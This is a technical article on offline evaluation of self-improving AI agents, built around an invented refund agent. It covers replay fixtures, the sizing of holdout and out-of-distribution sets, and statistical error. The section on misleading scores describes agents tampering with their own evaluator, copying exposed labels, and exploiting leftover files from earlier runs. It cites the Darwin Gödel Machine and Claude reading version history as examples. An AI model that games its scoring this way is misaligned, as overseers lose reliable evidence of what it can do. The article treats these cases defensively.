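# Offline evaluation of self-improving AI agents with recorded cases, hidden holdouts and out-of-distribution tests

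## What is measured when an agent changes itself

An AI agent consists of a language model and the software around it: the prompts that instruct the model, the tools it uses, its memory, and the code that connects them. A self-improving agent changes some of these parts, or the model's weights, and keeps the changes for later runs. A change can also make the agent worse, so there must be a way to decide which changes to keep. Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine, a theoretical design from the 2000s, would accept only changes that it could prove beneficial. In *Darwin Gödel Machine*, Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) judged such proofs impossible in practice and replaced them with a test. The changed agent works through a set of programming tasks, and its score is the evidence that the change helped. Many systems now work this way, though the survey *From Existing Methods to New Research Ideas*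 (Zhou, Yu and colleagues, 2026) also lists some that keep every change without a check.

Offline evaluation runs such a test on recorded cases, without live services or real users. Zhou and colleagues use "offline" differently, to mean that the agent may no longer update itself during the test, whether or not it can reach a live system.

### One round of the loop

The running example is an invented agent that a shop uses to answer customers who want refunds. Its four tools let it look up an order, look up the refund policy, issue a refund, and hand the conversation to a human. The shop has recorded 300 past requests and given each case a label, which is the correct outcome, such as "refund 38.50" or "refuse, the return period is over". Of the 300 cases, 180 are public, meaning the agent may study them in full, including their labels. Another 80 form the holdout set, hidden cases of the same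 kind. The last 40 form the out-of-distribution (OOD) set, hidden cases that differ from the public ones by involving a new product line and a new currency.

A round starts with the version now in use, the incumbent. It works through the public cases and gets 126 of 180 right, or 70%. The proposer, which is the part of the system that generates changes and is often the agent itself, reads the 54 failures. In several of them the customer returned one item from a bundle and the agent refunded the whole bundle. The proposer therefore adds an instruction to look up the price of the single item first. The incumbent plus this instruction is the candidate. Next the evaluator, meaning the code, data and rules that produce a score, runs the candidate and compares its outcomes with the labels. A rule then either promotes the candidate, so that it replaces the incumbent, or rejects it, and the next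 round begins from whichever version survived. Zhou and colleagues write the round as

$$A_{t+1} = R\big(A_t, (F \circ P)(A_t)\big),$$

where $P$ generates a candidate from the current system $A_t$, $F$ attaches feedback to it, and $R$ decides what to retain.

The rule inside $R$ is often crude. According to *PACE* (2026), current self-evolving agents mostly decide by "unguarded point estimates", which means they keep whichever version scores higher, with no allowance for error. *Infinity Machine* (2026) describes a self-improving research agent with a more careful gate. A candidate may change at most 12 files, must not lose more than 0.03 on either the visible or the hidden tasks, and may cost at most 1.5 times as much as the incumbent. If it gains more than 0.3, the system holds it back for a human to inspect, because a jump that large may have a cause other than a better agent.

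In ordinary testing, a score only describes the agent. In a self-improvement loop, the score also selects the next version of the agent, and later proposals build on that version, so a fault in the evaluator can become part of how the agent behaves. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents* describes a grader with such a fault. One of the company's models first scored 42% on CORE-Bench, a test of reproducing scientific results, partly because the grader expected 96.124991… and marked 96.12 as wrong. After staff fixed this and other faults and gave the model a less restrictive scaffold, it scored 95%. A self-improvement loop using the original grader would have favoured candidates that printed more digits.

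A holdout can measure an agent's changes without guiding them if it is run only after the last change. *Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (2026) describes a system that improves embodied agents in simulation, using five starting states per task to guide 15 rounds of changes. After the last round, the researchers froze every saved version and ran it on ten other starting states per task, which had played no part in any decision. These results came too late to prevent a bad promotion. If the refund shop wants its holdout to block bad candidates, it has to use the holdout results when deciding what to promote, and from then on those results also guide the agent's changes.

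### True performance and the score

The shop has little interest in how the agent does on 80 old requests. It wants to know about the requests still to come. Sun, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?*, make this precise. Let $Q$ be the distribution of tasks, $W$ a single draw from it (including any randomness in how the run unfolds), and $s(A,W)$ the score of version $A$ on that draw, between 0 and 1. The true performance of $A$ is its expected score over everything that could come up, with common tasks counting for more than rare ones:

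$$V(A) = \mathbb{E}_{W \sim Q}\,[\,s(A,W)\,].$$

The true improvement of candidate $B$ over incumbent $A$ is the difference between their true performances, $V(B) - V(A)$. Promoting $B$ is a false promotion if this difference is zero or negative, whatever the two agents scored.

The evaluator yields an average over a finite set of cases, which can differ from the unobserved $V(A)$. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, from the US standards institute NIST, uses "benchmark accuracy" for accuracy on the questions in the test and "generalized accuracy" for accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. Two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy. *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (Ren, Chen and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines a self-improving agent's capability as its expected score over a held-out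 distribution, so that real gains can be distinguished from artifacts of the improvement process.

The definition does not fix $Q$. If the shop extends its return period from 14 to 30 days, refusals that were correct yesterday become errors, and $V(A)$ changes although the agent has not. A claim that an agent improved is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the distribution. Changes in $Q$ are an everyday problem. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer-service agent at the delivery company Meituan whose policies, tools and prompts change on their own schedule. The paper therefore sets the conditions for replacing the old model separately for each combination of policy, tools and prompts, rather than averaging across them.

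### How far off a small test can be

For a pass/fail score, the standard error gives the typical distance between the measured success rate and the true one. NIST computes it as the standard deviation of the results divided by the square root of the number of cases. With a success probability $p$ and $n$ independent cases this comes to

$$\mathrm{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}.$$

At a 70% success rate, $p(1-p)$ is 0.21. The standard error is $\sqrt{0.21/80} \approx 0.051$, or about 5 percentage points, on the 80 holdout cases and $\sqrt{0.21/40} \approx 0.072$, or about 7 percentage points, on the 40 OOD cases.

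| Set | Cases | Standard error at 70% | Approximate 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | 180 | 3.4 points | 63–77% |
| Holdout | 80 | 5.1 points | 60–80% |
| OOD | 40 | 7.2 points | 56–84% |

The row for the public set holds only for an agent that nobody has tuned on those cases. The ranges are also rough because they rely on the normal approximation. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that such intervals contain the true value less often than they should when the test is small, and recommends other methods below a few hundred cases. Adding cases narrows the ranges slowly, and a standard error of one percentage point would take 2,100 cases. In *NetArena* (2025), a benchmark for agents that manage computer networks, sets of 100 to 150 queries could not clearly separate the agents, but 5,000 generated queries on one of its tasks showed a clear winner. A shop with 300 recorded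 refunds has no way to generate more cases like this.

Suppose the new bundle instruction raises the holdout result from 56 to 60 correct cases out of 80, a gain of 5 points. Because both versions ran on the same cases, the shop can look only at those where their results differ. Say there are 16, with the candidate correct on 10 and the old version correct on 6. If the two versions were equally good, each of these cases would be a coin toss, and the candidate would come out ahead on 10 or more of them 23% of the time, so the result is weak evidence for promoting it. On a test of 80 cases, the 0.03 tolerance of *Infinity Machine* would also be smaller than one standard error.

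Some of this error comes from which cases happen to be in the set, and some from the agent, which may solve a case on one run and fail it on the next. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus, 2026) isolates the agent's share by running coding agents ten times each on the same 500 tasks, about 60,000 runs in total. Depending on the configuration, the best and worst of the ten scores were 2.2 to 6.0 points apart. Setting the temperature to zero, which in theory makes a model's output deterministic, did not remove the variation. The paper concludes that a reported gain of 2 or 3 points from single runs may be noise. Repeating each case would reduce this part of the error for the refund agent, but not the part that comes from having only 80 cases.

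The Darwin Gödel Machine provides a real example of such errors. During its search it scored candidates on 50 tasks from Polyglot, a benchmark of programming exercises in several languages, and the best agent's score rose from 14.0% to 38.0%. Zhang and colleagues then ran the first and the best agent on the full benchmark, where the rise was from 14.2% to 30.7%. The agent did improve, but by about a third less than the search scores suggested. With 50 tasks the standard error at 38% is 7 points, roughly the size of the shortfall, so chance alone could explain it. But the search also chose the best agent by that same score, which favours agents that scored high by luck.

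### Three ways a score misleads

The first is chance, which has a larger effect when a search picks the best of several candidates. Suppose eight candidates are all exactly as good as the incumbent, and each one's holdout gain is pure noise with a standard error of 5 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the eight will show a gain of about 7 points on average. Sun and colleagues add two further sources of false promotions. Many rounds give many chances of a mistake, and later candidates are built using earlier results on the same cases, which can cause adaptive overfitting. The refund agent could come to fit the quirks of its 80 holdout cases without ever seeing one of them, because changes that happened to suit those cases were kept. None of this requires cheating, and a fresh set of cases would expose the problem.

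Label exposure occurs when the hidden answers, or information that reveals them, reach the agent or the proposer. Suppose the shop saved its order records after each request was closed. The record for a holdout case may then already list the refund that a human clerk issued, and a candidate that learns to copy this field will score very well. Fresh cases would not help if the shop recorded them in the same way. Anthropic saw a related problem in its own tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history from earlier attempts.

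In evaluator tampering, the agent changes how the score is computed or reported. An agent that can edit its own code may also be able to edit the function that compares refund amounts, and raising the tolerance from 0.05 to 500 would turn most failures into passes. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced an early real case, which supports keeping the evaluator out of the agent's control. A larger test doesn't protect against tampering or exposure, because adding cases reduces the standard error but doesn't remove the bias in the score.

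### What offline evaluation gives up, and what it gains

The alternative is to try each candidate on real customers, usually in a randomised comparison with the current version. This measures what the shop cares about, but it is slow and can harm customers. Anthropic says such comparisons take days or weeks, while offline tests can run on every change and be repeated under the same conditions without harming users. The difference in speed determines which searches are feasible for a self-improving agent. The Darwin Gödel Machine produced 80 new versions in a run of about two weeks. Testing each version on live traffic for a week, one after another, would have taken about a year and a half.

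However, offline evaluation cannot show how the customer would react to the changed agent. If the candidate asks a question that the old agent never asked, the recording contains no answer. Recorded cases also become outdated, and a good score on requests that no longer resemble current ones creates false confidence. Live experiments remain the standard for deciding whether a change helps users, as *From Offline Proxies to Online Decisions* (2026) argues, and an offline score can help choose what to try only if someone has measured how well it predicts the live result.

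A few teams have compared offline scores with live results. *Building Customer Support AI Agents at 100M-User Scale* (2026) reports that offline gains accompanied gains in customer satisfaction across successive versions of one support agent. This is encouraging, but it covers only about a dozen versions, and variants with poor offline scores had already been screened out, so it can't show whether any of those would have done well with customers. The Meituan results are more mixed. After its initial training, the in-house model of Jiang and colleagues completed many more simulated cases than the untuned model it started from, yet inspectors confirmed more failures in its conversations. Over five rounds of self-improvement, its simulation accuracy rose only from 93.0% to 94.1%, while user satisfaction went from 4.6 points below that of the old model to 1.7 above. Inspection of the conversations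 tracked this change much better, with the rate of bad cases falling from 6.42% to 1.97%. The choice of offline score therefore matters a great deal, and Meituan promotes a candidate only after a live comparison and a person's approval.

Researchers disagree about which of these problems deserves the most attention. Some, including Sun and colleagues, hold that a reused holdout must reveal very little, because every result returned to the proposer carries information about the hidden cases. Others reply that reuse seldom does much harm in practice, and that the better system still tends to score higher on heavily reused tests. Those who worry mainly about exposure and tampering want the evaluator and the labels kept out of the agent's reach, since no statistical correction can fix a score that the agent can rewrite. The most sceptical researchers think that no offline record, however clean,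 can establish how an agent will behave once it is deployed.

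## How recorded cases stand in for live systems

The refund agent needs responses to its calls to work through a recorded request, but an offline test must not send those calls to the shop's real systems. The evaluator therefore uses fixtures, which are recorded inputs, environment states or tool responses that replace a live system. Engineers call this replay. It is easy when the agent acts as it did in the recording, but a changed agent often acts differently.

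### Capturing a run

Recording a run starts with finding every point where it depends on something outside the agent's own code. *Chronicle* (Chawla and Koul, 2026) calls these points boundaries. They include calls to the model and to tools, as well as decisions about which step comes next. A developer marks each boundary with a one-line annotation. Whenever the run crosses it, the Chronicle software saves the input, the output, and details such as the model version and sampling settings. Recording adds 23 microseconds and at most 1.44 kilobytes per crossing, so overhead is no obstacle. Marking every boundary is harder. If a developer misses a call whose result changes over time, that call runs live during replay and Chronicle does not detect it.

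The clock is easy to forget. If the refund agent replays a request from March in December and reads today's date, it will conclude that the return period is over and refuse. The evaluator will then mark a sensible decision as an error. The date has to be part of the fixture, as in this recording of the incumbent handling a customer who returned one item from a bundle:

| Boundary | Stored input | Stored output |
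|---|---|---|
| Clock | none | 3 March, 10:12 |
| Order lookup, call 1 | order 4417 | bundle of three items, 90.00 paid, delivered 25 February |
| Policy lookup, call 1 | bundles | return within 14 days; single items at their listed price |
| Refund, call 1 | order 4417, 90.00 | accepted |

The table leaves out the model calls. The label, "refund 38.50", sits with the evaluator and not in the fixture.

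Such a record contains names, addresses and payment details, so the recorder has to remove them before saving anything. Automatic removal misses a good deal. *NovaFabric*, by Seyedkazemi Ardebili (2026), describes an open-source recorder for agent runs with a scanner that looks for known patterns. The scanner's documented gaps include passwords, access tokens, database connection strings and personal data in general. A refund request is mostly personal data, so the shop would need a separate step to mask it consistently. If customer 80213 becomes "C-001" in the stored order, every later call that includes the customer number has to use "C-001" too, or replay will not find the matching response.

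Song (2026), in *Agentic Behavior Engineering*, recommends that a domain expert review each fixture before anyone relies on it. The expert should not tidy up the data, because real order records have missing fields, contradict each other and sometimes fail to load. An agent tested only on clean records may report a failed lookup as "no such order". Song also fixes the versions of everything except the candidate: the cases, evaluator, fixtures, model settings and software libraries. Correcting a case creates a new version of the dataset, and both the incumbent and the candidate must then be rerun on it.

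Fixed versions do not guarantee that a run will repeat. Liu and Lu (2026), in *Replay Fidelity in LLM Agent Evaluation*, took 71 failed runs from AppWorld, a benchmark with simulated everyday apps, and reran the recorded code with the original settings. They counted a replay as faithful if the printed outputs, the database changes and the test verdict all matched. Of the 71 replays, 42 were faithful. When they also reset the random number generator to the same value before every step, 68 were. Logins explain much of the gap, because each one produces an access token with a random expiry time. Among the 30 runs with two or more login requests, the reset raised the number of faithful replays from 1 to 27. The 41 runs with at most one login replayed faithfully with or without the reset.

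Most of the original mismatches were less serious than they looked. Of the 29 failed replays, 25 differed in the text about token expiry, and 24 of those reached the right database state and verdict when Liu and Lu let them continue. The other four are more worrying for an evaluator because their outputs and verdicts matched the recording but the database contained different rows. In one further case the rows matched too, but the same password-reset request then stored a different reset code because the hidden state of the random number generator differed. Two runs can therefore match on every check and still diverge at the next call. This matters for the refund agent whenever a later step reads something random, such as a refund reference number.

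### Matching a call to its recording

The simplest form of replay returns the stored responses in the sequence in which they were recorded. Song calls this sequential trace replay and argues that it doesn't work for agents. In the table above, the incumbent looked up the order record and then the policy. Suppose a candidate looks up the policy first. Neither lookup changes anything, so the live systems would return the same two responses in either sequence. Sequential replay instead returns the order record when the candidate requests the policy, and the policy when it requests the order record. The candidate will probably fail the case even though nothing is wrong with the candidate.

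Song's alternative matches each call by its arguments and the state of the simulated session. It first converts the arguments to a standard form, so that "4417" and "#4417" count as the same order. Both lookups then get the right response, whichever the agent makes first.

Matching calls by their arguments alone would not be enough, because earlier actions can change what a call should return. *TVCACHE* (Vijaya Kumar, Kataria and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a coding agent that reads a file, changes it, and reads it again. The two reads have identical arguments, so a store that matches only on the tool and its arguments returns the old contents the second time. The refund agent has the same problem if it issues a refund and then looks up the order to confirm it. The stored record still shows no refund, so the agent may well issue another.

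TVCACHE was built to speed up training, and it returns a stored result only if the agent's whole history of calls matches a recorded history. Otherwise it copies a saved sandbox, an isolated environment in the state of the last matching call, and executes the remaining calls there. Taken literally, this rule would treat the swapped lookups as a new history. Developers can therefore mark tools that change nothing, and TVCACHE leaves those out of the comparison. A stored response then has the key

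$$k = (\text{tool},\ \text{arguments},\ w_1, \dots, w_m),$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_m$ are the state-changing calls that the agent has made so far in the case. Swapping the two lookups leaves both keys as they were, since no state-changing call comes before either of them. A lookup after the refund has a different key from a lookup before it.

Chronicle uses a simpler rule and gives the $k$th call to a tool the $k$th recorded response for that tool. It stops if the number of calls differs from the recording. The order and policy lookups can happen in either order, because each tool has its own sequence of responses. But if a customer asks about two orders and the candidate looks them up in the opposite order, it will get each order's record under the other's number. Chawla and Koul acknowledge that their check misses reorderings that keep the counts unchanged.

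| How replay chooses a response | Order and policy lookups swapped | Order looked up again after the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Next response in the recording | wrong record | right only if every earlier call is unchanged |
| Next response for the same tool | right | right only if the number of lookups is unchanged |
| Same tool and arguments | right | may be out of date |
| Same tool, arguments and earlier changes | right | right if the recording has this call, otherwise no match |

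### Calls that nobody recorded

The bundle candidate looks up the price of the single item, which the incumbent never did, so the recording has no response to return and better matching cannot supply one. Song's rule is that recorded observations are no longer valid once a candidate leaves the recorded path. This is a serious problem for evaluating a self-improving agent, because the recording has the fewest usable responses for the candidates that differ most from the incumbent.

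NovaFabric's replay fails closed, so any departure from the recording, such as an unrecorded call or a recorded response that the agent never used, ends the run with an error. This is sensible for reproducing an incident, but as a rule for promotion it would reject a candidate that solved the case with one fewer lookup. NovaFabric also has a permissive mode that logs departures and continues, but in that mode some kinds of model call go to the real provider. NovaFabric reports network connections during replay without blocking them, so a test that must stay offline needs a separate barrier.

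Stopping the replay at an unrecorded call avoids inventing an answer, as long as the evaluator does not count the stopped case as a failure. Suppose a candidate gets 52 of the 80 holdout cases right and 16 wrong, and the other 12 stop at an unrecorded call. The candidate scores 65% if the evaluator counts those 12 as failures and 76% if it drops them, while the incumbent scores 70%. The replay shows only that the candidate would have solved between 65% and 80% of the cases, and because that range includes 70%, it does not settle which agent is better. A loop that counts every unrecorded call as a failure will also keep selecting candidates that behave like the incumbent.

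The shop could instead write a local simulator, a small program with its own database of orders, policies and refunds. It would compute each answer from the current state, so it could answer the new price lookup, and a lookup after a refund would show the refund. But the shop would have to build the simulator and keep it consistent with the live system. *MCP-Persona* (2026) describes checking such a program by reconstructing the real system's state before each recorded call, loading that state into the simulated tools, and comparing the responses. Without the same starting state, a simulator can fail merely because it lacks the customer in question. The check covers only recorded calls. If the shop's payment provider rejects partial refunds on orders with a voucher, and no recording contains such a case, the simulator will probably accept them.

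The third option is to let a language model write the missing response. This needs no new code for each tool, and it can work well for calls that only read data. *GroupTravelBench* (2026) uses it for small variations in travel searches. When a search has no exact match, the benchmark gives a model the eight most similar recorded calls, and the model writes a plausible result. The benchmark logs these invented results separately and never adds them to the store of real ones, so researchers can later replace them by calling the real service.

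Language models are less accurate at simulating a tool call when the call changes the system's state. In *EnvSimBench* (2026), Liu, Hui and colleagues gave seven leading models the current state of a simulated system, a tool call and the tool's source code, and asked for the response and the new state. The models got the state right in 97% to 100% of cases when the call changed nothing, but accuracy fell steeply when it changed something. DeepSeek-V3.2 reproduced the new state exactly in 22% of cases with one or two changes and in 8.5% of cases with three to six. Its text responses were right in 80% and 76.5% of those cases, respectively, so an agent would often have seen a correct confirmation when the new state was wrong. A refund could easily fall into the group with three to six changes, since it changes the order, the payment and the customer's history.

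Exact agreement is a strict standard, and these models answered without extended reasoning. *Simulate to Generalize* (2026) used a looser standard, validity as judged by another model, and got much better results. The judging model accepted 96.0% of 26,716 simulated responses, but only 88.7% of those for reads that depended on an earlier change. The sample came only from runs in which the agent had succeeded, so it would miss simulator errors that made an agent fail.

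In *OccuBench* (2026), a model simulating a staffing task left a database specialist off the roster, although the task description named that person, and the agent failed despite taking a correct approach. *Gecko* (2026) measured how simulated tools affect scoring. A model acting as judge recognised 96.7% of successful runs with real tools and 91.3% with simulated ones, while its recognition of failed runs stayed at 87.5%. Such errors might be tolerable in a single comparison, but in a self-improvement loop the proposer adapts to the results. If the simulator accepts refunds that the real system would reject, the loop will produce an agent that tries to issue them.

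### How much of a replay is real

Firefly combines these options and reports how often it used each. Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Firefly*, let a language model explore 993 tools on 240 public servers and stored every call with its result. From those results they built tasks with known answers, and then a simulator to replace the live servers. An exact match gets the stored result. For a near match, a language model decides whether a stored result answers the call, whether to write a new one based on similar results, or whether to return an error. The outcomes over 124,765 calls, from 16 evaluations of a small model at different stages of training, were:

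| Outcome | Share of all calls |
|---|---|
| Stored result for an exact match | 33.1% |
| Stored result chosen by a language model | 18.4% |
| New response written by a language model | 13.8% |
| Error returned to the agent | 34.7% |

Lu and colleagues report that 78.9% of delivered responses were byte-identical replays of real outputs (the first two rows). A language model wrote the other 21.1%. These percentages exclude calls that returned errors. Of all calls, 51.5% returned a real recorded result, and more than a third returned only an error message.

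This is a problem if many of the rejected calls were reasonable. In failed runs, 66.8% of calls differed greatly from anything in the store, which Lu and colleagues take as a sign that the errors fall mostly on wrong calls. About 24% of the calls in successful runs also departed from the recorded solution, so agents can sometimes succeed by other routes. These figures are somewhat reassuring, but the first is hard to interpret because an agent that took a valid, unexplored route would get an error and might fail as a result, and its calls would then count towards the same figure. Lu and colleagues also note that the errors may steer the agent towards paths that have already been explored.

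The refund shop should not expect to do as well as Firefly. Lu and colleagues kept only the servers whose tools store nothing between calls and need no login, about 240 of roughly 3,000, so their simulator did not have to handle state. But two of the refund agent's four tools, issuing a refund and handing over to a human, change state.

### Running the changed part for real

Replay can also fail by using recorded responses in place of the code being tested. Suppose the proposer rewrites the refund tool's code, but the evaluator answers every refund call with the stored "accepted". The new code never runs, so its contents can't affect the result.

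Chawla and Koul avoid this with a method they call cut-point replay. The tester chooses which boundaries run live with new code and replays the rest from the record. They tried it on six incidents. In one, an agent used an order number as the refund amount. The others were an invoice in the wrong currency, an email to too many people, a payout to a substituted account, the deletion of a production file, and a trade in which the tool treated a dollar amount as a number of shares and sold about $190,000 worth instead of the requested $1,000 or so. Each incident includes the faulty tool and a corrected version with a guard, such as a cap on the amount.

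The cut-point tests failed all six faulty tools and passed all six corrected ones, as well as 30 harmless rewordings. A baseline that replayed the record at every boundary failed both the faulty and the corrected tools, because it always returned the recorded unsafe result. The same people wrote the incidents, the guards and the tests, so these results show only that the mechanism works.

A harder test used mutants, copies of the corrected tools with one small change each, such as a different constant or "and" in place of "or". A test catches a mutant if its verdict differs from the verdict on the unchanged tool. Chawla and Koul generated 192 mutants, with these results:

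| Result | Mutants |
|---|---|
| Caught with the tool running live | 51 |
| Caught with every boundary served from the record | 0 |
| Impossible to catch with any test built from these recordings | 110 |
| Missed, though they changed the output | 31 |

Of the 82 mutants that could have been caught, the live tests found 62%. The 31 they missed changed details such as a status label but still blocked the unsafe action. The 110 mutants that could not have been caught are the more important limit. Some altered code that the recorded input never reached, and others altered the guard without changing its decision on that input. For example, if the recorded refund is 5,000 and the cap is 200, a mutant that raises the cap to 400 still blocks the refund. Each incident supplied only one input, so a shop that wants to know where its cap lies needs recordings of refunds above and below it, however the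 replay works.

This study simulated every model call with fixed code. Its twenty repetitions without divergence therefore don't show how consistent a real model would be, since a real model can answer the same prompt differently each time. This matters for the refund shop because most of its candidates change the prompt. The stored replies were generated from the old prompt, so testing a new one requires calling the model. The tools can still use fixtures, but the results will again be subject to the run-to-run variation that Bjarnason and colleagues measured.

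### When one case changes the next

Tools that run in a simulator or sandbox can leave changes behind. This most directly threatens a comparison because the incumbent and the candidate work through the same cases. If they share a database, the candidate may find that the incumbent has already refunded order 4417, refuse to refund it again, and lose the case because it ran second.

Restoring the database between runs is not always enough, because some changes arrive after the agent stops. A payment service, for example, may confirm a refund at once and post it a moment later. Casheekar and Tangirala (2026), in *When Is an Agent Evaluation Over?*, isolated this effect by replaying fixed tool calls against a local service that applied each change after 0, 25, 100 or 250 milliseconds, with 50 trials at each delay. For the same agent actions, 50 of the 200 runs counted as successes when the researchers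 scored the state as soon as the agent stopped, and all 200 did when they waited for the change to finish.

Casheekar and Tangirala then let a second run follow the first on the same service. In 150 of 200 pairs, the delayed change from the first run overwrote a value that the second run needed, and the second run failed. This happened in every pair with a delay above zero. It never happened when each run had its own storage area, or when the evaluator waited for the pending change, restored and checked the starting value, and then began the next run. The order matters because a change that arrives after the reset undoes it. Casheekar and Tangirala chose the delays themselves, so their counts demonstrate the mechanism but don't measure how common it is.

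In at least one real case, reported by the UK's AI Security Institute in August 2026, an agent in a cybersecurity test left behind instructions and files that later test runs found and used. Published benchmarks often include too little information to rule out this kind of carryover. Of the ten that Casheekar and Tangirala reviewed, eight had full descriptions of how state was reset or deliberately kept, but six had no stated rule for operations still running when the agent stops. Only one reviewer classified the benchmarks, and some may have undocumented safeguards.

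The safest approach is to start each case in a new environment. *RECREATIONWORLD* (2026), a set of test environments for agents that operate computers, starts every evaluation on a fresh copy of the platform and installs the files it needs as fixtures. Song also resets the agent's own memory, so that the order of the cases does not affect the result. A self-improving agent should start every case with any memory that the proposer has made part of the candidate, unchanged, and anything the agent writes during a case should be erased afterwards. If the shop wants to test learning from one customer to the next, the whole sequence of customers is one trial, so the standard error for 80 independent cases no longer applies.

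### Stored telemetry at Datadog

Datadog, which sells software for monitoring computer systems, published an account in April 2026 of how it tests an agent that investigates outages. In *How we built a real-world evaluation platform for autonomous SRE agents*, Barton says the team began to need such tests after a feature that looked sensible made investigations worse. The feature added the name of the affected service to the agent's starting information, which helped in a handful of test cases but brought in irrelevant data elsewhere. Testing each tool separately could not show this, because the errors lay in how the agent combined the results. Repeating old investigations on the live systems did not work either, because the systems had changed and the monitoring data had expired.

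Each of Datadog's recorded cases pairs the true cause of an outage with what the team calls a world snapshot. For a program that ran out of memory, the snapshot stores the queries for the memory measurements, logs and recent deployments rather than the raw data. The platform builds a simulated environment from the snapshot and keeps its data separate from every other case's.

The first snapshots contained only signals connected to the cause, and the agent did better on them than in real investigations because it had few irrelevant leads to follow. The team therefore added unrelated components that belonged to the same team or platform or had a similar name. The pass rate fell by roughly 11%. The number of cases fell by 35%, because the team had to discard many of the narrow ones and could not recover expired data. Because the set of cases also changed, the added noise may not explain the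 whole drop in the pass rate.

Wider snapshots also reduce the number of calls without an answer, but they have to be taken while the data still exists. The refund shop would have to store each order in full on the day of the request, including the item prices that the incumbent never looked up. A simulator loaded with that order could then answer the bundle candidate's new lookup.

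## How the public, holdout and out-of-distribution sets are chosen

The refund shop can now replay its 300 recorded requests, and it has to decide which of them the agent may learn from. It splits them into 180 public, 80 holdout and 40 out-of-distribution (OOD) cases. It also has to decide who can read each set and how closely the hidden cases should resemble the public ones.

### Who sees each set, and when it runs

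The holdout tests whether a gain on the public cases carries over to other requests of the same kind, and the OOD set tests whether it survives a change the shop expects. Neither test works if the proposer has studied its cases.

| Set | What the proposer sees | What the evaluator reports | When it runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | messages, labels, runs and results | everything, case by case | every round |
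| Holdout | no cases or labels | one pass rate, to the promotion rule | when a candidate has done well on the public set |
| OOD | no cases or labels | one pass rate per named change, to the shop's staff | before a release |

*LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes a similar arrangement for agents that review contracts. One component splits the cases into training and hidden sets once per run, and passes only the training cases to the components that diagnose failures and write new prompts. It extracts only a pass rate from the hidden cases. Even one pass rate per round reveals a little about those cases, which becomes a problem over many rounds, as the next section explains.

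The candidate has to read a hidden customer's message to answer it. Since the candidate and the proposer are often the same program, the shop must also control what that program keeps afterwards. In *Self-Evolving Agents Can Repair Failures but Struggle to Generalize from Them*, Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) reserve the held-out tasks before anything else. At each checkpoint, they switch off learning by freezing the agent's memory, skills and surrounding code, run every held-out task once, and keep the results out of later updates.

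If the agent kept learning while being tested on the holdout, its notes from one hidden case could affect the next. The notes would also stay in memory for the next round, so the holdout would in effect become public.

Machine-learning researchers usually call a holdout used to decide promotions a validation set, and many also keep a separate test set that they don't use for any decision. *OmniHarness-RSI* (2026), for example, divides each dataset into one part for finding improvements, one for accepting them and one for the final measurement. With 300 cases, the refund shop hardly has enough for a fourth set, but it could use the requests that arrive after the last round instead.

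### Keeping near-copies on one side of the split

If the shop assigns requests to the sets individually at random, a customer's two messages about the same order may be split between the public set and the holdout. The same can happen to requests that get most of their wording from a web form, or to dozens of nearly identical complaints about a faulty batch of kettles. If 20 of the 80 holdout cases have a near-duplicate in the public set, the incumbent, which usually passes 70% of cases, will fail about 6 of them. A candidate that has only memorised the public answers can get those 6 right, which raises the holdout score from 56 to 62, or by 7.5 percentage points, although the candidate is no better at new requests.

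The remedy is to group related cases first and put each group entirely in one set. For the shop, a group is all the messages from one customer, or all the messages built on one template. For a coding agent, it is often a repository, because two bugs in the same repository share files, tests and conventions. If a case belongs to two groups, those groups have to be merged. But if most customers use the same web form, merging produces one enormous group, and the shop must then decide whether a shared customer or a shared template would help a memorising agent more.

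Automatic checks for duplicates find only some near-copies. *SelfImprove-Bench* (Xu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) generates game tasks for self-improving agents. Its software creates the held-out tasks first, then rejects any training task whose hash, a short fingerprint computed from the task's description, matches that of a held-out task. Xu and colleagues point out that this check can miss duplicates because the description includes a random seed, so two tasks can have different hashes and still produce the same game. Order numbers would have the same effect in the refund data, so the shop should blank out names, numbers and dates before it compares messages.

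An agent tends to pass or fail related cases together, so 80 cases from 50 customers contain less information than 80 independent ones. The standard error of 5 points assumes independent cases and is therefore too small.

If the shop splits its cases by date and hides the latest requests, the holdout imitates deployment, where the agent always faces requests that came after its training cases. But the policy and the mix of products may have changed in the meantime, so a poor score could reflect either those changes or adaptive overfitting. The shop can separate the two by drawing the public and holdout sets from the same months and keeping a later month as an OOD set. Many things change over time, so this OOD set doesn't isolate a single factor, but it tests a shift that the shop is certain to face.

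### Building out-of-distribution cases

*AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argues that the more general a claim developers make about an agent, the more the holdout needs to differ from the public cases. If the agent will only ever meet one kind of case, new samples of that kind are enough. If it has to keep doing one task while conditions change, the holdout needs out-of-distribution samples of that task. A claim of competence across a domain, such as web browsing, requires hidden tasks, and a claim of full generality requires hidden domains. Of the 33 agent benchmarks the paper reviews, 8 had or planned a holdout at the right level of generality, and 17 had no holdout and gave no sign of planning one.

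Kapoor and colleagues' main example is WebArena, a benchmark of 812 tasks on copies of real websites. The leading agent at the time, STeP, scored 35.8%, more than ten points above the next best. Its developers had written fixed routines for the benchmark's tasks. For example, to find a user's profile on the copy of Reddit, the agent added a fixed ending to the web address, a method that would stop working if the site changed its addresses. Kapoor and colleagues object that a buyer would misread the score as a measure of how well the agent handles websites in general. They don't blame STeP's developers, who set out to solve known tasks.

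By this reasoning, the refund shop needs out-of-distribution cases to claim that its agent can handle refunds as products and policies change. It could not call the agent a general customer-service agent, because none of its 300 cases involves a missing parcel or a forgotten password.

The shop's 40 OOD cases are hard to interpret because they involve a new product line and a new currency at once. If a candidate gains 10 points on the holdout but loses 5 on these cases, it may have mishandled the currency or the return rules for the new products, and the shop can't tell which from the score. Even a good score could hide a loss on one change behind a gain on the other. The shop should vary one named factor at a time, with 20 cases for each, and add a few combined cases later if it suspects that the changes interact. Each score would be less precise, with a standard error of about 10 points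 on 20 cases at a score of 70%.

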